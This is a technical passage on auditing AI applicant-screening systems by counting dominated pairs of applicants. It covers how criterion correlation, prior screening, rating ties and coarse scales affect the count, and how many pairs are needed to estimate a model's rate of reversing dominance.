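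Real criteria aren't all equally correlated. They more often form groups, such as technical skills and dealing with people. Suppose ten criteria form two independent groups of five, with correlations of 0.5 inside each group. In a pair of applicants, a given one leads on every criterion in a group with probability 1/6, and on all ten criteria with probability 1/36. Either applicant could be the one who leads, so one dominates the other in 1/18 of pairs, or 27,750 pairs among 1,000 applicants. The average correlation over all 45 pairs of criteria is 0.22, for which the table would give a number somewhat above 18,300. At least in this example, the average correlation gives the right order of magnitude.

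An auditor who has the full table of correlations $R$ can also calculate a guaranteed minimum for normal ratings. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-$k$-CSP* is a paper on a problem in computer science, but a theorem that *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-$k$-CSP* (2026) proves along the way implies that

$$\text{comparable share} \ge 2^{1-d}\exp\left(\frac{d - \mathbf{1}^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\pi}\right).$$

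The term $\mathbf{1}^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of $R$, and it equals $d$ when the criteria are uncorrelated. The minimum is fairly close to the actual number of pairs when correlations are weak, but far below it when they are strong. With ten criteria and 1,000 applicants, it guarantees about 4,400 of the 6,600 pairs at a correlation of 0.1, but only about 13,200 of the 90,800 at a correlation of 0.5.

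Correlated rating errors make the criteria look more closely related than they are, so the forecast includes false pairs. The auditor should therefore estimate the correlations from ratings made one criterion at a time.

### Pools that someone has already screened

An auditor may receive only the applications that survived an earlier screen. If that screen ranked applicants on a total score, survivors who are weaker on one criterion tend to be stronger on another, so the screen removes many of the dominated pairs.

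*A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) demonstrates the trade-off with 1,000 simulated cases in which two measures, A and B, had a correlation of 0.50. Among the cases in the top half on A plus B, the correlation dropped to 0.05. When the two measures started out uncorrelated, it dropped to $-0.47$. The correlation drops because someone with a low score on A can only reach a high total with a very high score on B. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) describes the same effect in university admissions, where some students get in despite a low test score because the rest of their application is exceptional.

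Stricter selection makes the trade-off stronger. In an example from *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, selecting 20% of 1,000 applicants on the sum of two measures produces a correlation of $-0.71$ between the two among those selected.

For two normally distributed criteria, the effect of selection on dominated pairs can be calculated exactly. If the criteria are uncorrelated before selection, keeping the top half of applicants by the sum of the two reduces the share of pairs in which one applicant dominates the other from 1/2 to 1/3. If the initial correlation is 0.5, the share falls from 2/3 to 0.49.

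Sackett and colleagues also found the effect in real admissions data. Tests of science knowledge and cognitive ability had a correlation of only 0.13 among 1,787 students who had passed an entrance examination for medical and dental school in Belgium. About 30% of candidates passed, based on a composite score that included both tests. Corrected for that selection, the correlation was 0.46. An auditor who relied on correlations among admitted students would therefore badly underestimate how many dominated pairs the full applicant pool holds. Applying the full pool's correlations to the admitted students would lead to an overestimate.

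The extreme case is a group of applicants with equal totals. A dominating applicant always has the higher total, whatever positive weights the total uses, so no two applicants in this group can form a dominated pair. Fill and Sun use distributions with a fixed total to show that a pool can have no dominated pairs, however large it is.

A shortlist comes close to this when there are many criteria. Suppose an employer rates applicants on ten independent, normally distributed criteria, each with a standard deviation of 1, and shortlists the top 10% by total score. In the unscreened pool, the totals of a dominated pair differ by 11.3 points on average. On the shortlist, the totals have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so hardly any two applicants are far enough apart. The expected number of dominated pairs on a shortlist of 100 is well below one, compared with about ten if the criteria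 were still independent.

Separate minimum requirements lower the correlation between criteria much less than selection on a total score does. When Sackett and colleagues removed the bottom quarter on A and then the bottom third of the remainder on B, the correlation fell only from 0.50 to 0.35, although as many applicants survived as in the selection on A plus B. If the criteria are independent, separate minimums leave the comparable share at exactly $2^{1-d}$, because the survivors' ratings are still independent. A total score also lowers the correlation less when its weights are very unequal. Selection on 10A plus B left a correlation of 0.25.

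An auditor should therefore ask for the whole pool, including rejected applications, and find out how any earlier screen worked. This matters even more if the audited model made the shortlist, because the shortlist leaves out everyone the model rejected. The auditor then can't find pairs in which the model shortlisted the dominated applicant and rejected the other. Applicants also screen themselves to some extent. People who are strong on everything may aim for better jobs, and people who are weak on everything may not apply, which would leave fewer dominated pairs even in a complete pool.

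### Rating a trial sample

The comparable share could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the criteria relate to each other, so the auditor needs to measure it. The simplest way is to draw pairs of applicants at random, rate them and count the dominated pairs.

This works well if the share of dominated pairs is large. With a share of 2/11, 100 random pairs would contain about 18 dominated ones. If the share is small, an auditor learns little from the sample. For $d$ independent criteria, Allmendinger and colleagues give the chance that $\mu$ random pairs contain no dominated pair as $(1 - 2^{1-d})^{\mu}$. With ten criteria and 100 pairs, that chance is 82%. An auditor who found none could not tell whether the full pool of 1,000 applicants held 10,000 dominated pairs or ten.

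One hundred separate pairs require ratings for 200 applicants. The auditor can learn much more from the same ratings by comparing all 200 applicants with each other, which gives 19,900 pairs. With ten independent criteria, the auditor would then expect to find 39 dominated pairs, with a standard deviation of about 17. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a pool with about 1,000 dominated pairs from one with 90,000.

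The comparisons overlap, so the usual margin of error for a proportion is too narrow. A better one starts from the individual applicants. For each applicant $i$ in a sample of $s$, let $h_i$ be the fraction of the other sampled applicants with whom $i$ forms a dominated pair. The average of these fractions is the estimated comparable share, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{2 \times \text{standard deviation of the } h_i}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

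Suppose that in a sample of 200 the average is 4% and the standard deviation of the $h_i$ is 6 percentage points. The standard error is then about 0.85 points, and a 95% range runs from about 2.3% to 5.7%. A pool of 1,000 applicants has 499,500 pairs, so the auditor can expect about 20,000 dominated pairs, with a 95% range of about 11,500 to 28,500.

If the sample of 200 contains no dominated pairs, the full pool probably has few. A pool of 1,000 has about 25 times as many pairs as the sample. If dominated pairs occurred independently, an auditor who found none in the sample could be 95% confident that the full pool held at most about 75. The real limit is somewhat higher because dominated pairs clump, but an auditor who needs several hundred can still stop after 2,000 ratings instead of making all 10,000.

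The estimate still includes false pairs, so the auditor should rate some of the pairs a second time and reduce the estimate by the proportion found to be false. The auditor can also use the trial ratings, without collecting more, to estimate how many pairs any shorter list of criteria would yield, but a higher yield alone does not justify dropping a criterion.

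## Handling ties and coarse ratings

The forecasts so far assumed that no two applicants tie on any criterion. On a scale from 1 to 5, two applicants picked at random tie on a given criterion at least a fifth of the time. Coarse ratings make strict dominance rarer, because a single tie rules it out, but they make dominance with ties more common, because they often turn a small advantage for the weaker applicant into a tie.

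### How ties change the count

Suppose the criteria are independent and each has $L$ equally likely levels. Two applicants tie on a criterion with probability $1/L$, and each is ahead in half of the remaining cases. A given applicant is therefore ahead with probability $(L-1)/2L$, and ahead or level with probability $(L+1)/2L$. As on a continuous scale, we raise these to the power $d$ and double the result. For dominance with ties, we also subtract the chance $L^{-d}$ that the two tie on everything:

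$$\text{comparable share} = 2\left[\left(\frac{L+1}{2L}\right)^{d} - L^{-d}\right], \qquad \text{strictly dominated share} = 2\left(\frac{L-1}{2L}\right)^{d}.$$

In a pool of 1,000 applicants rated from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, one applicant scores at least as high as another on all ten with probability $0.6^{10} \approx 0.00605$. The chance that two applicants tie on all ten is about one in ten million, small enough to ignore, so doubling the first probability and multiplying by the 499,500 pairs in the pool gives about 6,040 dominated pairs. Strict dominance, which requires a higher score on every criterion, has probability $0.4^{10} \approx 0.000105$ and gives about 105 pairs, compared with 976 on the continuous scale.

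| Equally likely levels | Dominated pairs | Strictly dominated pairs | Dominated pairs that stay dominated on a continuous scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55,300 | 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 17,300 | 17 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 6,040 | 105 | 16% |
| 10 | 2,530 | 340 | 39% |
| 100 | 1,080 | 882 | 91% |
| Continuous | 976 | 976 | 100% |

With yes-or-no ratings, more than a tenth of all pairs are dominated, but the expected number of strict pairs in the pool is below one. Coarse ratings also let an auditor use many more criteria before the expected number of dominated pairs falls to one. For 1,000 applicants, that happens at about 27 criteria with five levels and 48 with yes-or-no ratings, compared with 20 on a continuous scale.

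### What the extra pairs are worth

The last column of the table depends on the assumption that the levels are a rounded version of some continuous quality, as when a rating of 3 for experience covers anything from three to five years.

Suppose ratings have five levels and A's rating on some criterion is at least as high as B's. In two thirds of such cases A's rating is higher, so A is really ahead. In the other third they tie, and either is equally likely to be ahead within the level. A is therefore really ahead with probability $2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6$ on one criterion, and with probability $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16%, on all ten. So 976 of the 6,040 pairs would also be dominated on a continuous scale, and in the other 5,060 or so, B is really ahead on at least one criterion.

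A model that reads the full application may use details that the rating leaves out. In the first example, A and B both got a 3 for experience. If B has five years and A has three, the two are incomparable, and a model that ranks B higher for that reason may be right. The auditor would record that ranking as a reversal.

This excuse is weaker for some pairs than for others, because a tie can hide a difference of at most one level. In the average dominated pair in this pool, A leads by two levels on 6.7 criteria and ties with B on the other 3.3. A two-level lead means a real lead of more than one level, so a model that gave equal weight to each level on each criterion would still rank A first. B could rank first only if the model gave the tied criteria more weight. An auditor who allows holistic weighing has to accept that possibility, but it is much more plausible when A leads by one level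 on two criteria and ties on the other eight.

Positive correlation between the criteria helps here, as it does with omitted criteria, so more than 16% of the pairs would then be genuine.

### Rounding and undominated applicants

Coarse ratings also change how many applicants appear undominated. Jacobovic and Zuk study this using a slightly different definition, under which a rival beats an applicant by being at least as good on every criterion, even if their ratings are identical. They prove that rounding can only lower an applicant's chance of being unbeaten. Rounding creates ties but never reverses an order, so a rival who was at least as good on every criterion before rounding still is afterwards.

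Ordinary dominance also requires the rival to be better on at least one criterion, and under that definition coarse ratings can raise or lower the number of undominated applicants. With two continuous criteria, only about 7.5 of 1,000 applicants are undominated. If the ratings are reduced to yes or no, with both equally likely, about 250 applicants get a yes on both, and nobody dominates them. With ten criteria, Jacobovic and Zuk's formula for yes-or-no ratings gives about 7 undominated applicants, compared with 765 on a continuous scale.

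Their main theorem also shows how far rounding moves the dividing line of $\ln n$ criteria, beyond which a given applicant is probably unbeaten. For ratings in general the line is at $\ln n / \gamma$, where

$$\gamma = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln S]$$

and $S$ is the fraction of the population rated at or above a random applicant on one criterion. For five equally likely levels, $S$ takes the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so $\gamma \approx 0.65$. For 1,000 applicants, the line moves from 6.9 criteria to 10.6. With yes-or-no ratings it moves to 19.9. The proof uses the definition in which identical ratings count against an applicant, but the authors' calculations for yes-or-no criteria suggest the same line for ordinary dominance.

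With ten criteria, a pool rated from 1 to 5 is therefore just below the line. Only about a third of the applicants appear undominated, far fewer than on a continuous scale. An employer who used such ratings to drop "dominated" applicants before interviews would lose many people whom no other applicant really dominates.

### Scales with fewer levels than they seem to have

Raters rarely use every level equally often. The formulas still hold if we replace $1/L$ with $t$, the actual chance that two applicants tie on a criterion. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, call $1/t$ the effective number of levels. They had three language models score 15,406 answers to general prompts. The models used the equivalent of 3.3 to 4.2 equally common levels on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 7 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model gave just 33 to 37 of the 101 possible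 scores, and most were multiples of five.

If DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three, produced ties at the same rate when rating applicants, the pool of 1,000 would have about 8,400 dominated pairs on the five-point scale and 3,700 on the 0–100 scale. About 12% of the pairs on the five-point scale and 26% of those on the 0–100 scale would be genuine. Asking a model for a score out of 100 therefore helps, but much less than the number of available scores suggests.

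Ratings can bunch even more tightly in hiring. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten interview questions, such as how the candidate had handled a conflict. Each question came with one answer from a popular online collection. The models rated the answers for mid-level and senior software jobs at three companies, on a scale of No Hire, Leaning No Hire, Leaning Hire, Hire and Strong Hire. They produced 4,600 ratings across 141 combinations of model, question, company and seniority, with 10 to 50 ratings per combination.

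| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| No Hire | 0.0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.43% |

The preprint puts the effective number of categories at 2.03, using entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread. Dominance depends on the chance of a tie, and by that measure the scale is even coarser, equivalent to 1.6 levels, because two ratings drawn at random agree 62% of the time. With ten independent criteria rated like this, 1,000 applicants would form about 114,000 apparent dominated pairs. Fewer than 1% of them would be genuine, and strict pairs would almost never occur.

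That is probably too pessimistic for applicant ratings. All ten answers came from a collection that people use to prepare for interviews, so none may have been terrible. The study also had no human ratings to show how much the answers differed. Repeated ratings of the same answer count separately in the totals, and the flagship models contributed only 10 ratings per combination, while most of the cheaper ones contributed 50. An auditor can check for the same problem by adding some clearly weak and some outstanding applications to a trial sample. If those applications still get ratings in the middle, the scale is too coarse for this purpose.

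Evidence from essay marking also suggests that models compress rating scales, though not always in the same part of the scale. The model judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compressed the scale overall but overused its lowest level. Across 1,548 combinations of essay and trait, the label based on two human raters was the lowest level once, while the five model judges each assigned that level between 30 and 376 times. Measuring the tie rate on each criterion is therefore safer than assuming a standard correction.

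### Which ties in the ratings to accept

The simplest rule is to accept no ties. In the pool with five levels, this leaves the 105 strict pairs, which are all genuine, but excludes 871 other genuine pairs. It also favours pairs with a wide gap between the applicants. The stronger applicant in a strict pair leads by 20 rating points on average over the ten criteria, compared with 13.3 points for all dominated pairs. A reversal in a strict pair is the safest evidence, but the wider gap makes reversals least likely in these pairs.

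A compromise is to require a lead on some minimum number of criteria. When A leads B on all but $t$ criteria and ties on those, each tie may hide a small difference. If these differences are independent and equally likely to favor either applicant, A is ahead on all $t$ tied criteria with probability $2^{-t}$.

| Criteria on which A must lead | Pairs accepted | Genuine pairs among them | Genuine share |
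|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 105 | 105 | 100% |
| At least 9 | 629 | 367 | 58% |
| At least 8 | 1,807 | 661 | 37% |
| At least 7 | 3,378 | 858 | 25% |
| At least 1 | 6,040 | 976 | 16% |

Even one tie is expensive. Allowing it adds 524 pairs, and half of them are false. A minimum number of leads is therefore a good way to decide which pairs to examine first, but a poor way to decide which reversals to report. (Keeping a pair despite an unresolved tie amounts to tolerating a small disadvantage, which a later section covers.)

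The auditor can do better by having a rater resolve the ties. The rater sees the two applications side by side and judges only the tied criterion, without knowing which applicant the model preferred. One comparison for each of the 524 pairs with a single tie should confirm dominance in about 262 of them. Adding the strict pairs brings the total to about 367.

Pairs with two ties need about 1.5 comparisons each, because the rater can stop as soon as B is ahead on one of the tied criteria. There are about 1,180 such pairs, so about 1,770 more comparisons would add 295 genuine pairs. Resolving every tie in all 6,040 pairs would take about 10,100 comparisons, slightly more than the auditor's original 10,000 ratings. It makes sense to start with the pairs that have the fewest ties and stop when there are enough genuine pairs.

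These comparisons are harder than the original ratings because applicants on the same level are similar. Suppose the rater gets 20% of the comparisons wrong. Then 80% of the one-tie pairs the rater confirms will be genuine, up from 50% before the comparison. That is still too low to skip the second rating of reversals.

Some ties need no resolving because the applicants really are equal on the criterion. If a job requires a nursing licence and both applicants hold it, neither can rank higher on that requirement. Nor can either rank higher on experience if both exceed an agreed cap on years. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) apply a strict version of this rule to invented candidates, counting two as equally competent only if they match exactly on the number of required skills, the number of relevant tasks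 and years of experience.

Criteria like this increase the number of genuine pairs. Suppose that four of the ten criteria are yes-or-no facts, each true of half the applicants, and the other six are continuous. The expected number of dominated pairs is then

$$499{,}500 \times 2 \times 0.75^4 \times 0.5^6 \approx 4{,}940,$$

about five times as many as with ten continuous criteria, and none of them depends on rounding. An auditor should therefore mark each criterion in advance as a fact or a matter of degree. Ties on facts can stand, and ties on matters of degree need a closer comparison.

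Applicants who share a label can still differ in ways that matter. Two applicants may both have a computer science degree, but one may have much better grades, and a model given their résumés can use them. The two are tied if the employer cares only whether an applicant has the degree, but if grades matter too, the auditor has merged two criteria into one.

### When the system gives both applicants the same result

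Ties in the ratings affect whether a pair is dominated. Ties can also occur in the output, when the screening system gives A and B the same score or decision even though A dominates B. The pair is still dominated, and the auditor has to decide how to count the result.

Researchers disagree on whether giving both candidates in a dominated pair the same score is an error. Cano and colleagues define monotonic classification so that such a tie is not a violation. Chen and Xiao count it as a failure, because they measure validity as the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate gets the higher score. Castleman and colleagues count ties and reversals separately.

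Counting undecided pairs separately is the most useful method, as the results for two Llama models in the software engineering test show. The models look about equally good if we count only how often they chose the better candidate, which was 74% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 72% for Llama 3.3 70B. But the smaller model declined to choose in 12% of pairs and the larger one in 26%. The smaller model therefore chose the worse candidate in about 14% of pairs, and the larger in only 2%.

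The auditor should therefore report three shares of all dominated pairs: those in which the system favours the stronger applicant, A, those in which it ties them, and those in which it favours the weaker applicant, B (reversals). Whether a tie harms A depends on what happens next. If both applicants reach the shortlist and the employer interviews everyone on it, A loses nothing. If only one place is left and the employer breaks ties at random, B gets it half the time. In that case, the auditor should add half of the ties to the reversals to estimate how often B wins. This gives 20% for the smaller Llama model and 15% for the larger.

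Leaving ties out of the denominator can make a system look much better than it is. Gondara and colleagues found this with Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of agreement between two rankings that partly excludes tied pairs from the denominator. Accept-or-reject verdicts agreed best with the reference ranking for two of the three models under tau-b, although they left the top score tied for 77 to 78% of prompts. The same verdicts agreed least for two of the three models under tau-a, which keeps tied pairs in the denominator but gives them no credit.

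The number of available scores also affects the reversal rate. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared 12 models' ratings of answers with GPT-4's preferences, though not on dominated pairs. With a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B agreed with GPT-4 in 50.1% of pairs, tied the answers in 42.5% and disagreed in 7.4%. With a scale from 1 to 10, it agreed in 61.2%, tied in 27.1% and disagreed in 11.7%. For all 12 models, both agreements and disagreements were more frequent with the 10-point scale.

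A system that gives finer scores can therefore show more reversals without being any worse at judging applicants. An auditor who compares two systems should put them on the same output scale, or at least compare all three shares. Averages over repeated runs rarely tie exactly, so the auditor also needs to choose in advance how small a difference counts as a tie.

The opposite test checks whether applicants with identical ratings get equal outputs. Cano and colleagues' definition requires this, and Castleman and colleagues likewise expect a model to abstain between equally qualified candidates. This is reasonable for their generated résumés, which have the same qualifications by design. But among 1,000 real applicants with ten independent yes-or-no ratings, about 490 pairs would have identical ratings, and most would differ in ways the ratings don't capture, so different scores for two such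 applicants are weak evidence of a fault.

An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can use them to find differences between applicants with tied scores. Girrbach and colleagues multiply each possible score by the probability that the model gives it, then add the results. Suppose the model gives a score of 3 a probability of 60% for both applicants, and puts the remaining 40% on 4 for A and on 2 for B. The weighted scores are 3.4 and 2.6, although the model would usually print a 3 for each. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a proof that printed scores can lose such differences while weighted scores keep them.

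In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, weighted scores generally ranked answers as well as or better than the ten-point scale with ties broken at random, though they worked poorly for some models. Weighted scores can help an auditor find out whether a model distinguishes A from B at all. But if the employer's system acts on the printed score, the auditor should still report the pair as a tie.

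## Comparable pairs counted in real rating data

Researchers who study monotonic classification often test their methods on sets of human-rated cases, each with ratings on several criteria and an overall score. An auditor can use such data to check forecasts of how many pairs are dominated, and to see how often human judges give the dominated case the higher overall score.

The Employee Selection set (ESL), which covers 488 applicants for industrial jobs, comes closest to an applicant pool. According to the notes in mldata's *Employee Selection (Ordinal ESL)*, expert psychologists at a recruiting company used psychometric tests and interviews to rate the applicants on four criteria. Each applicant also has an overall score for fitness for the job. Cardoso (2005) reports in *Classification of Ordinal Data* that the ratings run from 0 to 9 and the overall score from 1 to 9.

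Cano and colleagues describe three other sets that often appear alongside ESL. The employee rejection/acceptance set (ERA) comes from an academic experiment on which qualities matter most in job candidates, so its candidates may be invented. The other two contain no applicants. In the lecturer evaluation set (LEV), MBA students rated their lecturers on qualities such as oral skills. In the social workers' decisions set (SWD), social workers assessed the risk to children of staying at home with their families.

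*Fuzzy k-Nearest Neighbors with monotonicity constraints* (González, García and colleagues, 2020) reports counts of comparable pairs in all four datasets. The last two columns of the table below give the forecasts for independent criteria, first without ties and then with five equally likely levels.

| Set | Cases | Criteria | Levels of overall score | Measured share | Forecast, no ties | Forecast, five levels |
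|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESL | 488 | 4 | 9 | 70.65% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| ERA | 1,000 | 4 | 9 | 16.77% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| LEV | 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 24.08% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| SWD | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 12.62% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The forecasts are roughly right for ERA and LEV and far too low for ESL and SWD. SWD has about 63,000 comparable pairs, more than ten times even the forecast with five levels.

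Across all 12 sets in the study, the average share is about one third. We can infer little about applicants from that average, because it also covers cars, houses and computers.

### Whether identical cases count

González and colleagues call two cases comparable if one is at least as good as the other on every criterion, so pairs with identical ratings also count. The shares of comparable pairs they report are therefore upper limits on the share of dominated pairs.

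For two of the other sets, the calculated percentages match the published ones exactly, which confirms that the counting is otherwise the same as in the formulas. The "balance" set has 625 cases, one for every combination of four ratings with five levels each, so no two cases are identical. One case dominates the other in 50,000 of its 195,000 pairs, or 25.64%. The car set has 1,728 cases, one for every combination of three criteria with four levels and three with three levels, and the same calculation gives 14.36%.

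Identical applicants probably make little difference in ESL. If the ratings were normally distributed before rounding, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.7 between any two criteria, only about 0.4% of pairs would be identical.

Identical pairs could matter more in ERA if the experimenters showed the same candidates to several people. For example, if 20 people each judged the same 50 candidates, 1.9% of all pairs would be identical, more than a tenth of the measured share. González and colleagues note that the traditional sets often contain cases with the same ratings but different overall scores, because different experts evaluated them.

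Other studies define the term differently, so an auditor who takes a comparable share from the literature should check the definition or recount without identical pairs.

### Why the forecasts miss

The share in ESL is most likely high because the criteria are correlated. If they were independent and each had ten equally likely levels, which match ESL's scale better than five, only 18.3% of pairs would be comparable. The psychologists based all four ratings on the same tests and interviews, so a strong interview could have raised all of them. Cano and colleagues also found that each of the four criteria was strongly related to the overall score (0.6 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1), compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in ERA and LEV. This doesn't directly measure how the criteria relate to each other, but criteria that are all strongly related to the same overall score are usually related to each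 other too.

Ties account for part of the measured share of comparable pairs in ESL. Without them, the four criteria would need a correlation of about 0.87 to produce that share, which is implausibly high for separate qualities. With ties, in the example with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a correlation of 0.7 gives a share of about 72%. Since different combinations of correlation and ties can produce the same share, an auditor can't tell from the share alone how many of the pairs would remain comparable if the ratings were finer.

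In SWD, too, a correlation of about 0.4 would explain the share of comparable pairs without any ties. Yes-or-no ratings would nearly explain it without any correlation, since ten independent criteria with two equally likely levels give 11.2%. Correlation and ties probably both contribute.

SWD also illustrates how adding criteria that don't affect the decision can make fewer pairs comparable. Cano and colleagues found almost no relationship between three of its ten criteria and the overall assessment. If those three were independent yes-or-no ratings, each equally likely to be yes or no, removing them would raise the comparable share from about 13% to about 30%. The social workers might still have used them in combination with other criteria, though, so the weak relationship isn't enough reason to drop them.

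The good match for LEV may be partly luck. Students who like a lecturer presumably give high ratings on everything, which should push the share of comparable pairs above the forecast for independent criteria. If the students used a five-point scale, the measured 24.08% could include almost none of this effect, because uneven use of the levels would also raise the share. If the scale had more levels, the figure could include some of it. Criteria with a correlation of 0.23 and no ties would give the same share.

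ERA's lower share could come from a finer scale, since about 13 equally likely levels would produce it if the criteria were independent. It could also come from how the experimenters chose the candidates. Candidates who are strong on one quality and weak on another help show which qualities people value, but they rarely dominate each other. The low share is therefore a poor guide to real applicants.

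### How often people reverse dominance

An auditor who finds that a model reverses 3% of dominated pairs will want to know whether human judges do better. Pijls and Potharst write in *Repairing non-monotone ordinal data sets by changing class labels* (2014) that real data usually contain relatively few such reversals, but they give no figures.

*Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification* (Cano, Luengo and García, 2018) provides the closest figure to a baseline. Across about a dozen data sets, including the four described here, an average of 2.1% of all pairs conflicted with dominance. The rate among comparable pairs is higher, because most pairs are incomparable and can't conflict. Eleven of the sets also appear in the study by González and colleagues, where an average of 32.5% of pairs are comparable. Dividing 2.1% by 32.5% gives a conflict rate of roughly 6.5%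 among comparable pairs.

That is a rough figure for human judges because some of the sets, such as the cars, contain no human judgements. The cars' overall scores come from a decision model. The average human rate in ESL, ERA, LEV and SWD could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20%, which it would reach if every conflict occurred in those four sets. The count also includes identical cases with different overall scores, which are inconsistencies but not reversals.

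The rate of reversals probably differs a lot between the four sets. González and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the overall score from the ratings. ESL and ERA both have nine levels of overall score, but the best average error was 0.31 levels for ESL and 1.28 for ERA. Applicants with similar ratings therefore seem to have received much more consistent overall scores in ESL than in ERA. Reversals are probably rarer in ESL as a result, though a classifier's errors are only indirect evidence of this.

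Reviewers for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, scored papers on four features and also ranked them overall. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that the order of the papers' median scores agreed with the reviewers' overall rankings in about 90% of cases. The other 10% includes incomparable papers, where a reviewer could reasonably care more about one feature than another, so the reversal rate for dominated papers is probably below 10%.

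Human judges look much worse when measured by the share of *cases* involved in a conflict than by the share of pairs. In the study by Cano, Luengo and García, 64.9% of cases conflicted with at least one other. With about 657 cases in a set, each case is in about 656 pairs, and 2.1% of those is almost 14 conflicts for the average case. The share of cases in conflict rises with the size of the pool even if the judges are equally consistent, so an auditor should report the share of pairs instead.

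The share of conflicting pairs has a weakness too, because it can stay low even when much of the scoring is careless. When the researchers moved 10% of the overall scores by one level, the share rose only from 2.1% to 2.4%, and moving 30% raised it to 2.8%. Many dominated pairs are far apart in overall score, so an error of one level doesn't change their order.

A model compared with these human judges should use the same scale they did. Many of the human scores tie because the scales have only four to nine levels, and ties don't count as conflicts.

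In LEV, the two scores in a pair often come from different students. A harsh student may rate one lecturer higher on every criterion than a generous student rates another, but still give a lower overall score. This looks like a reversal, although each student may be consistent. In an audit of a single model, differences between raters can't explain a reversal, so the human reversal rate in LEV is too lenient a standard.

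The best baseline would come from having the employer's own recruiters score a sample of the same applicants on the same scale. The auditor could then compare the recruiters' reversal rate with the model's on the same pairs. If that isn't possible, the auditor can use ESL, which is publicly available, remove the identical pairs, and count how often the dominated applicant has the higher overall score.

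### Longer lists and smaller pools

ESL shows that real applicants can form far more dominated pairs than the independence formula predicts, but its data cover only four criteria. Of the nine data sets that Cano and colleagues list as the most used in monotonic classification research, only ESL and ERA concern jobs, and ERA also has four criteria.

If an auditor adds criteria, the share of comparable pairs will depend mainly on which ones. Suppose the ESL applicants also had ratings on six more criteria, without ties. If the new criteria were unrelated to the old ones and to each other, each would halve the comparable share, which would fall from 71% to about 1.1%. If every two of the ten criteria had a correlation of 0.87, the share would still be about 56%. An auditor can't tell which figure is closer without rating some applicants on the new criteria.

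Large shares of comparable pairs are possible even in sets with more criteria. The Boston housing set in the study by González and colleagues has 13 criteria, and 14.85% of its pairs are comparable, about 600 times the forecast for independent criteria without ties. But this may not hold for applicants, because the features of a neighbourhood may be much more closely related than a nursing licence and a willingness to work nights.

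The number of dominated pairs also depends on how many applicants each job has. If all 572 CVs in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues were for one job, the study's seven criteria would give about 2,550 dominated pairs, assuming independence and no ties. If the CVs were spread evenly over six jobs, there would be about 420, because an auditor should compare only applicants for the same job. The total number of CVs in a benchmark can therefore be a misleading guide to how many pairs it holds. Some recent studies, such as those by Castleman and colleagues and by Chen and Xiao, avoid the problem by not using a real pool.

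A single vacancy may attract far fewer than 572 applicants. With 90 applicants and ten criteria, the forecast for independent criteria without ties is

$$\frac{90 \times 89}{2^{10}} \approx 8$$

dominated pairs. Five equally likely levels would raise the number to about 48, but only the same 8 or so would remain dominated on a continuous scale. If the pool had SWD's comparable share of 12.62%, it would contain about 505 comparable pairs, including any identical ones. All of those pairs would still come from the same 90 people.

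## Judging how much the pairs found can prove

A pool of 90 applicants can contain 505 comparable pairs, but an auditor who treats them as 505 separate tests will greatly overstate the evidence. How much the pairs prove depends on how many there are, how often they share an applicant, and how far apart the two applicants in each pair are.

The number of pairs needed also depends on what the auditor wants to show. One reversal can show that the stated criteria fail to explain a particular decision. Estimating how often a model reverses dominance, or concluding that it doesn't, takes many pairs.

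### What one reversal settles

If a confirmed reversal recurs across repeated runs and in both orders, the stated criteria cannot fully explain that decision, even if the pool has only one dominated pair.

A single reversal shows very little about how often the model reverses dominance. If an auditor finds one reversal among 39 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's reversal rate runs from 0.06% to 13.5%. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the model reverses dominance so rarely that finding a case was luck, or often enough to make it unfit for use.

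### How many pairs it takes to see a reversal

If a model reverses a share $r$ of dominated pairs, and the pairs are independent, the chance that $n$ pairs contain no reversal is $(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when a run of failures is long enough to treat an event as practically impossible.

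| Reversal rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the numbers of pairs needed to see a reversal, but the auditor also has to confirm it. In the earlier example with ten criteria and a 5% error rate, a second rating confirmed about 60% of real reversals. A model with a 2% reversal rate would produce confirmed reversals in 1.2% of pairs, so the auditor would need 249 pairs instead of 149.

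The formula also works backwards. A pool of 200 applicants rated on ten independent criteria has about 39 dominated pairs. If the auditor finds no reversals in 39 independent pairs, the highest rate that remains plausible is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/39} \approx 7.4\%.$$

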